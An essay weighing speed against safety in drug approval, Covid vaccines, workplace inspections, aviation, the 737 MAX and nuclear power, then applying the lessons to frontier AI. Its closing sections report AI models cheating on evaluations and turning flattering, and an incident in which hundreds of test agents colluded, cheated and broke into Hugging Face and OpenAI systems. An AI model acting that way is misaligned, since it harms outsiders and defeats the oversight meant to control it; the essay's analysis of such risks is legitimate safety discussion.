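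In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that quick reviews are careless. The FDA probably finishes easy cases early, so both findings may partly reflect how difficult the cases were.

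Cohen and colleagues handled this problem better by looking at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, when officials like to finish pending work. A difficult review may run up to its legal deadline, but there is no obvious reason for it to end in December. Yet regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea together issued 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals in the Asian countries also rose in the week before Lunar New Year, while those in the United States and Europe did not.

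Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths, than similar drugs approved at other times. The December drugs did not seem more complex or novel, and companies had not timed their applications to arrive then. Doctors and patients report side effects unevenly, so the reports are a rough measure. Still, together with the work on legal deadlines, these reports make it likely that rushing the end of a review does some harm.

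The harm may come less from approving the wrong drugs than from approving drugs with poor instructions. Reviewers settle the wording of the label, including doses and warnings, at the end of the review. In a 2003 government survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried about rushing this step. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system also went before outside advisory committees less often than earlier drugs.

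### Did faster review harm patients overall?

Drugs approved near a deadline could be more dangerous than others even if the average drug is as safe as before. GAO found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw 6 of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the act (3.1 percent) and 9 of the 259 approved in the eight years after it (3.5 percent). With one fewer withdrawal in the later group, the rate would not have risen, and the FDA objected that there was no real increase.

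Studies using broader measures reached different conclusions. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, found no association between review time and serious side effects. That same year, the economist Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more of them, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the act, up from 21.2 before it, but couldn't establish that the act caused the increase.

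A patient can also die waiting for a good drug. Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost, even if the act was to blame for every withdrawn drug and none of those drugs had helped anyone.

On these figures, the act probably did more good than harm, but the margin is uncertain and smaller than it looks. The conversion uses a value of $100,000 per year of life. Philipson and colleagues mention values of up to $300,000, which would reduce the benefit to between 60,000 and 103,000 years. They also inferred the benefit from sales rather than from patients' health, and the estimate of harm left out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

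A simple calculation shows why staff and deadlines can pull in different directions. Suppose a full review needs W reviewer-days of work and the FDA assigns k reviewers, who can divide the work evenly. The review takes W/k days. If a deadline ends it after D days, the work left undone is

$$U = \max(0,\; W - kD)$$

In an invented example, an ordinary application needs 1,000 reviewer-days and a difficult one needs 2,400.

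| Reviewers | Deadline | Ordinary application | Difficult application | Work left undone on the difficult one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 200 days | 480 days | None |
| 10 | None | 100 days | 240 days | None |
| 5 | 200 days | 200 days | 200 days | 1,400 reviewer-days |
| 10 | 200 days | 100 days | 200 days | 400 reviewer-days |

Extra reviewers speed up the review of both applications without skipping any of it. The deadline doesn't affect the ordinary application, but it cuts short the review of the difficult one, which may need the most care. The 1992 act resembles the last row. Its extra staff could have made most reviews faster and at least as thorough, while its deadline made a minority less thorough. The average drug would then be about as safe as before.

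A deadline may still have uses that the formula leaves out. Without one, staff might delay easy cases, and companies probably would not have agreed to pay the fees without some promise of faster review.

In 2012 Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which gives companies with promising drugs more advice from the FDA while they are still running trials. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) found that it shortened clinical development by 23 percent with no effect on the drugs' later safety. The designation saved time in planning and trials without giving reviewers less time to evaluate the drugs.

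### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with the goal of delivering 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Scientists had a head start because work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein a vaccine should target. Moderna had given its vaccine to a first volunteer two months before the programme was announced.

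Developers normally take one step at a time, so that a failure at any stage saves the cost of the next. In 2020 they overlapped the steps:

1. Companies ran small safety trials in people alongside some of the animal studies, instead of waiting for those to finish.
2. They recruited clinics for the large trials while the small ones were still going on.
3. They equipped factories and made doses during the large trials, although a bad result would have made the doses worthless.
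4. The FDA read the data in instalments, so it had less left to read when the final application arrived.

The two fastest vaccines reached the public in less than a year.

| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer | 16 March | 23 April |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| First results | 16 November | 9 November |
| Application to the FDA | 30 November | 20 November |
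| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | 11 December |
| Participants in the large trial | About 30,000 | About 44,000 |
| Covid-19 cases, vaccine against placebo | 11 against 185 | 8 against 162 |

The government financed the third step before anyone knew the results. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Moderna received almost $1 billion for development and an order for 100 million doses worth about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but had an order worth $1.95 billion if its vaccine succeeded. Backing several vaccines reduced the risk that none would work. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the six would work was 88 percent.

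Money also bought speed inside the trials. A vaccine trial needs enough cases of the disease to compare the two groups. If n people receive a placebo and a fraction r of them fall ill each month, collecting E cases takes about

$$t = \frac{E}{n\,r}$$

months. With r at 0.5 percent, 15,000 people on placebo produce 150 cases in two months, while 1,500 people would need 20 months. Large trials are therefore faster as well as more informative. The epidemic helped too, because infections surged in the autumn of 2020 and raised r.

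The companies kept the main safeguards. They chose at random who received the vaccine, and neither the volunteers nor the staff assessing them knew who had. The FDA wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. In October it also told companies that half of the participants must have been followed for at least two months after their last dose, a wait that more money or volunteers couldn't shorten. It set this rule because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

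### What the speed cost

By the end of 2020 the programme's budget had reached about $18 billion, or roughly $55 for each American. Some of the money went on failures, as the government had expected. It promised up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine and up to about $2.1 billion for one from Sanofi and GSK, and the FDA never authorised either.

Haste also caused trouble in manufacturing. A Baltimore contractor made ingredients for two companies' vaccines in the same factory and contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's with material from AstraZeneca's. The mistake wasted money and time and spoiled up to 15 million doses, but quality checks caught it before any reached the public.

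Other risks could only emerge in use. If a side effect strikes a fraction q of the people vaccinated, the chance that a trial with n vaccinated people contains no case is about

$$e^{-qn}$$

In a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people, a side effect that affects one in a million has a 98 percent chance of not appearing. A trial would need about 3 million vaccinated people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Running the usual steps one after another would not have revealed such a rare effect either, because the trials would have been no bigger.

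In April 2021 American authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of nearly 7 million people vaccinated with it, developed an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets. The company's trial had produced one similar case, too few to establish a link. Inflammation of the heart muscle after the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines also became clear only in 2021. It was most common in young men. About one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 developed it after the second Pfizer dose, and few participants in Pfizer's trial were that young.

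The large trials had excluded pregnant women, so questions about pregnancy also had to be answered later, as did questions about long-term effects. Early authorisation made some of these questions harder to answer. Once a vaccine was available, the companies offered it to the volunteers who had received a placebo, and most of the comparison group was lost within months. That was fair to the volunteers, but later studies had to compare people who had chosen vaccination with people who hadn't.

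### Buying capacity and imposing a date

Operation Warp Speed also had a target date, which it missed. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the goal. But the date applied to the programme's managers, who could respond by spending more, and not to the FDA's decision on whether a vaccine was safe enough.

President Trump had spoken of having a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA kept its two-month rule, which made that practically impossible. If the agency had faced a legal deadline of 3 November, it would have had to refuse the vaccines or judge them on less evidence. The user fee act, by contrast, set deadlines for the reviewers themselves.

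Extra capacity lets people finish the same work sooner. A deadline motivates them to work faster, but if they can't, they have to leave something out or finish late. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the FDA mainly feared criticism rather than lost money. In a mathematical model he built with Justin Grimmer, doubling the penalty for lateness could increase errors fourfold or more. He therefore favoured relying less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources" (Harvard Gazette, 2008).

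Adding capacity can take resources from other safety work, as it did at the FDA, and the new capacity can be poor in quality, as it was in Baltimore. Abolishing legal deadlines wouldn't end all haste, since regulators rush in December without being told to.

### Why AI is harder to review

OpenAI reportedly cut both the time and the resources for testing, which would be like setting a deadline for drug review without adding the extra reviewers. But drugs and AI models are only partly comparable.

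The tablets a pharmacy sells contain the same substance that trial volunteers took, so the trial results still apply years later. An AI developer can retrain a model, change its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and each change can alter its behaviour. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model start flattering users within days. A review of the earlier version would have missed this, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review, and might face dozens of these decisions a year.

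Drug reviewers also agree on how to run a trial. They can count the people who fall ill in two groups and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. AI evaluators have no equally accepted way to measure the risk that a model will help build a weapon or escape human control, so extra evaluators might add less than extra drug reviewers did. Unlike a vaccine, a model can also cheat on its tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

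Regulators could also halt the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six known cases of a rare clotting disorder, because side effects appear in individual people. Some AI failures might give similar warning. For example, bad medical advice might harm a few users before it harms many. But no one can withdraw a model after its weights have been released for anyone to download, and a loss of control could go unrecognized until it had already caused a disaster.

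## What do inspections, aviation and nuclear power show about safety rules and output?

Drug regulators mostly make one decision about each product, but safety rules in factories, aircraft and power stations apply every day, and businesses often complain that they reduce output. Here efficiency means producing more goods, flights or electricity for the same money, and safety means protection against accidents.

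### What a random inspection changes

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt, and injuries at such workplaces tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because an inspection often makes a firm record injuries it used to leave out.

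Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs than the controls. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 2 to 18 percent for injuries and from 8 to 51 percent for costs.

How much comfort an employer can take from "no detectable job loss" depends on the outcome. Levine (2012) gave Congress these figures:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
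|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The study's results suggest that inspections are unlikely to have cut jobs by more than half a percent, but they can't rule out an 8 percent fall in sales. By 2006, about 18 of the inspected firms (4.4 percent) and 23 of the controls (5.6 percent) had closed. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that the effect of inspections on the share of firms that closed could be anywhere from a drop of about four percentage points to a rise of nearly two.

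The cost of complying could also be too small to detect within these ranges. The average firm had 34 employees and, on Levine's figures, an annual payroll of about $2.3 million. Spending $20,000 on machine guards and training would equal less than 1 percent of that.

Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Most of that sum is savings on indirect costs, such as lost production, which executives in a survey put at two to five dollars for every dollar of direct injury costs. The direct saving was about $33,000, and part of it went to insurers, which may explain why firms had not made the improvements on their own.

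The study was also further from a randomized experiment than its title suggests. A review by the US Department of Labor rated its causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the list from which the inspection agency drew its random sample, so they had to choose the controls themselves. Inspectors could also skip some of the firms on the list.

A later trial of federal inspections avoided this problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had chosen by lottery which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the same three researchers obtained the results for 13,251 of them. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. The reduction narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers found no significant effect on sales, employment or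 business survival.

The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA visited only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24 percent of the others within three years. If the lottery raised the chance of an inspection by only 56 percentage points, the effect of an actual inspection would be about 3 ÷ 0.56, or 5 percent. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), uses a different method and a longer period, and estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 injuries over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so on this estimate the agency spent roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented.

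OSHA could also have prevented more injuries without inspecting more workplaces. It is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

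### Do unsafe companies live longer?

Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The tension between worker safety and organization survival*, found that dangerous companies survived longer than safe ones, which would be surprising if safety cost firms so little. They followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and counted injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or disabled them permanently. Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* reports that organisations with claims for such injuries survived up to 56 percent longer than those without. Most of the research team had expected safer companies to do better.

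One possible explanation is that firms that survive longer have more time to have an injury, even if neglecting safety brings no benefit. Suppose every firm has a 10 percent chance of a serious injury each year, and injuries have no effect on survival. A firm that closes after two years has a 19 percent chance of having had one, while a firm that lasts 20 years has an 88 percent chance. Anyone who simply compared firms with and without injuries would wrongly conclude that injuries help firms survive. Pagell and colleagues had quarterly figures, which help to avoid this error, and adjusted for growth, staff turnover, output per worker and industry. But a company with plenty of orders may both survive longer and injure more people, and their data could not show why injuries and survival were linked.

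Even if the result is causal, it is compatible with the inspection trials. Having claims benefited large, old companies most. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claims were more likely to harm the survival of small, young or fast-growing organisations. The Californian firms averaged 34 employees, close to the size at which Pagell and colleagues found almost no advantage in being unsafe.

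The two kinds of study also concern different amounts of safety. When an inspector orders a firm to repair a guardrail, the repair is a cheap improvement that the firm had overlooked, so the firm was inside its trade-off curve. Oregon State University's *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020) describes the much higher cost of preventing all harm to workers. A firm could therefore gain from its first few repairs even if it would lose money on the last ones.

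*Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* cites research in which safety and production supported each other when a company managed them together, but could conflict when separate departments ran them. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* summarises a study by Caskey and Ozel that linked investor pressure to meet profit forecasts with more injuries, because managers increased workloads and cut safety spending. Rasmussen's model of drift towards the boundary predicts this.

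### How flying became safer while traffic grew

Airlines made 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the risk per flight fell. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* cites more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. At five per million, the flights of 2025 would have produced about 176 fatal accidents, but Airbus counted three.

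The improvement has continued. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the rate of fatal accidents was 60 percent lower in the decade to 2025 than in the decade before, although departures rose by 22 percent.

Both manufacturers left out the worst crash of 2025, whose cause investigators had not yet classified. An Air India Boeing 787 came down shortly after take-off in June and killed 260 people, about three quarters of that year's deaths in fatal jet accidents. Including this crash would raise Airbus' rate for the year from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights. Cirium, which isn't a manufacturer, counted nine fatal accidents in 2024 in its *Airline Safety Review 2024* (2025). Airbus counted four, presumably because it leaves out propeller aircraft. Cirium still found 2024 to be the second safest year on record by accident rate.

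Safety improved partly because airlines learn from each other's near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach chart, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. The American government then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs because pilots might not trust the regulator that can punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty.

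A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and courts can't use its conclusions to award damages. It can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules.

The FAA must certify each new type of aircraft before it enters service. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight-hours, and no single fault may cause it. The world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. If every jet had a component with exactly that failure rate, it would cause about one crash every 13 years.

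Airbus gives much of the credit to technology. Its latest generation of aircraft has computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Over ten years, these aircraft had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus has a commercial interest in this explanation, and some of the difference may be due to better pilot training at airlines that can afford new aircraft. New aircraft also burn less fuel, so an airline that bought them to save money probably became safer too.

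Aviation's record shows that strict safety rules can coexist with a twentyfold increase in output. It doesn't prove that the rules made traffic grow, since rising incomes and falling fares also increased demand. Airlines also still face financial pressure, and the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable American airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

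Boeing built the 737 MAX under the same certification system. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

Boeing was in a hurry to develop the 737 MAX because its European rival, Airbus, had launched a more economical jet, the A320neo. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, congressional investigators found that Boeing tried hard to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

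The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow, so one faulty sensor could set it off. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a faulty sensor did so on the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day's crew counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

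Information also failed to reach the right people on a larger scale. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal accidents over about 45 years (Good Morning America), or about one every three years. Regulators let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash happened before Boeing finished it.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. This is common practice and means the regulator needs fewer staff, but the people who check the design are then employed by a company with a deadline. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee staff took this as evidence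 that the rules needed to be fixed.

The haste left even shareholders worse off. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Boeing was still making settlement payments of about $0.7 billion to the Justice Department.

### A cap on production

The problem continued despite these losses. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX six minutes after take-off, and eight people had minor injuries. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the failure to Boeing's factory. Workers had opened the panel to reach rivets that needed repair, without completing the required paperwork. None of the specialists who were supposed to close it were on duty the next day, and whoever closed it left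 out four bolts. Because there was no paperwork, nobody inspected the work. The panel then moved upward over successive flights until it came off.

The NTSB found that the FAA had known about repeated problems of this kind and had not made Boeing fix them. Soon after the accident, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the jets at 38 a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls this cap "unprecedented".

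The cap hardly limited Boeing for more than a year, even though it looks like a direct exchange of output for safety. The company slowed its line to reduce unfinished and out-of-sequence work, a strike stopped production in the autumn of 2024, and output didn't reach 38 a month until the spring of 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October and approved 47 in May 2026. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that in September 2026 Boeing had still not stabilized production at 47 a month, because it couldn't make wings fast enough. Abolishing the cap at that point would therefore not have produced more aircraft.

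Boeing did not lack demand either, since it had orders for more than 6,300 commercial aircraft. Its commercial division still lost $697 million in the third quarter. Reuters' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) attributes the loss to less profitable deliveries and higher production costs. Boeing plans to increase 737 production to 52 a month with a second assembly site in Everett, near Seattle. By late November, the FAA had added the 737 to that factory's production certificate but had not finished the audit that Boeing must pass before delivering aircraft from there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

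Outsiders have only indirect evidence that quality has improved. The FAA tracks measures such as the hours Boeing spends correcting mistakes on each aircraft, and it wouldn't have raised the limit twice if these had been getting worse. In September 2025 it also let Boeing resume some of the final safety certifications that the FAA had taken over. Hours of rework are a useful measure of both safety and output, because correcting a mistake later delays the aircraft and, as the missing bolts show, creates a chance for another mistake.

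### Why reactors became expensive to build

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that safety rules made unaffordable. American reactors begun in the 1970s cost several times as much as those begun a decade earlier, and utilities cancelled many of them.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. The researchers concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. South Korea built similar reactors one after another, with the same companies, while American utilities ordered many different designs.

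Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study leaves out interest, because it uses "overnight" costs, the price of a reactor if builders could finish it in one night. That matters a great deal for a question about regulation, since one thing rules can do is cause delay. If a utility spends an overnight cost K evenly over T years and borrows at an interest rate r, it owes

$$K \cdot \frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

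when the reactor opens. In an invented example, a $5 billion reactor financed at 8 percent costs $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $9.2 billion if it takes 14. The study would record $5 billion in both cases. The Korean figures also came from the industry, and in 2012 and 2013 investigators there found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. Some of the low cost may therefore reflect less checking.

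*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than to standard reactor equipment. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

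But regulation can itself raise soft costs. If a regulator changes a rule halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans, and workers have to wait or redo finished work. An accountant would record this as low productivity and extra supervision. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, utilities had to alter dozens of plants they were already building. So regulation could have caused half or more of the increase, even though more than half of it was in soft costs.

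The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, had trouble with both a new safety rule and construction. They opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. A 2009 rule on aircraft impacts led the designers to change the building around the reactor. The builders also started before the detailed design was complete and received faulty prefabricated sections, and the reactor's supplier went bankrupt. A strict rule that is settled before construction may well cost less than a milder one that keeps changing.

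### Running reactors more safely and for longer

At operating reactors, safety and output have mostly improved together. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, partly because unexpected shutdowns became much rarer. These shutdowns are expensive, and they also strain equipment and test the safety systems.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates every American nuclear plant and shares lessons among its members. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies realised that one careless operator could ruin them all.

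Stronger profit motives didn't undo this. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared them with the reactors that hadn't, and found that safety did not deteriorate and improved on some measures. A company that earns more from every hour of operation has a strong reason to prevent faults that cause shutdowns. The study provides little evidence about the rarest accidents, because none happened.

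### How low is "reasonably achievable"?

American nuclear rules limit radiation doses and also require operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle is based on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so even a tiny dose adds some risk.

Critics object that ALARA has no stopping point. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argues that whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can say that operators are able to afford more protection, so the saving disappears. This is the reverse of what happens in the race models in which companies turn every gain in safety into speed.

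Defenders reply that the word "reasonably" includes cost. In 2022 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) valued avoided radiation at about $5,200 per person-rem, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. If a measure costs c and reduces the total dose by ΔD, it is worthwhile when

$$c < 5200\,\Delta D$$

Suppose new shielding would spare 200 workers 0.05 rem each per year for 20 years. That is 200 person-rem, so it would be reasonable to spend up to $1.04 million on the shielding. The formula sets a clear limit on spending, but only if inspectors and operators apply it, and a utility that fears an argument with its regulator may spend more.

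Scientists disagree about the risk from small doses. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States estimated that the rate of death from solid cancers rises by 52 percent per gray. By that estimate, a year at the American limit for workers, 0.05 gray for gamma radiation, would raise the death rate from these cancers by 2.6 percent. The finding supports the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, though smoking and other habits make such small effects hard to isolate.

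Too much caution can also cause deaths. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03, including accidents. By these estimates, a rule that makes reactors slightly safer but leads a utility to burn coal instead causes more deaths than it prevents.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the assumption behind it, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order gave the commission until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. It also called for staff cuts, although some parts of the agency could grow. The American drug regulator, by contrast, received extra reviewers along with its deadlines. The NRC did work faster on TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, completing the safety evaluation in December 2025 after 18 months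 instead of the scheduled 27.

The Department of Energy, which can authorise test reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, went further. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had cut more than 750 pages from its safety and security orders and dropped the ALARA requirement. It had shared the new versions with reactor companies but not the public.

If Eash-Gates and colleagues are right about soft costs, abolishing ALARA alone will save little on construction. Stable rules and repeated designs might save more without allowing higher radiation doses. Harm from looser limits would also be hard to detect, because cancers caused by radiation look like other cancers and may take decades to appear.

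### Which of these industries does frontier AI resemble?

The three cases differ in who gets hurt, how soon anyone notices, and whether competitors hear about it.

| | Workplaces | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the harm | Employees | Passengers and crew | People living nearby | Users and outsiders, possibly everyone |
| How soon people notice | At once for injuries, years later for disease | Usually at once | Soon for a meltdown, decades later for cancer | Soon for many errors, perhaps too late for misuse or loss of control |
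| Whether companies share lessons | Rarely | Routinely | Routinely | Sometimes |

Some AI hazards, such as the open internet connection in Claude's cybersecurity tests, are like a broken guardrail in that an inspector can check for them without understanding how the model works. An outside inspector with a short list of such hazards could probably prevent some incidents at little expense. But AI inspectors would not have decades of injury records, as OSHA's do, to help them decide what belongs on the list.

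Aviation is a good model for dealing with everyday failures of AI agents, because these failures are frequent and many leave a record that an investigator can read. But they are easier to miss than a crash, so somebody has to look for them. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old transcripts. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but no board with the independence and powers of the NTSB investigates them.

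AI companies also have some of the nuclear industry's reasons to watch each other, since a disaster at one could bring severe rules for all. But American utilities in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by telling another how to avoid a shutdown. AI developers compete directly, and a detailed account of a failure might reveal how they train their models. Airlines also compete but still share safety reports, which suggests that rivalry need not prevent sharing if a trusted outsider collects the information and removes the names.

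Frontier AI differs most from aviation in its risk of catastrophe. With 35 million flights a year, regulators can measure a very small risk directly. Nobody can do that for an event that must not happen even once, so nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The NRC's benchmark is one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, so that rate would mean two cases. Five large power reactors have melted down, three of them at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled backup systems at several reactors at once. An estimate for an AI system would be even less reliable, because engineers have no comparable failure rates for its parts and no complete list of the ways it could escape control.

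## Which constraints could be loosened in frontier AI?

In September 2026 the AI industry began arguing in public about how fast it should develop AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", or limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is.

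Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was the incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

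OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well the models could attack software. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

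According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained passwords and some private data, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Many of them already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

Amodei calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", and the evidence partly supports this description. The agents spent days on a goal nobody had given them, and some deliberately ended their own attempts at the test to gather information for the others. But Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way. Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, though this forecast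 is his own judgement.

### Three steps, and why not in 2023

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
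3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The others depend on people outside the company.

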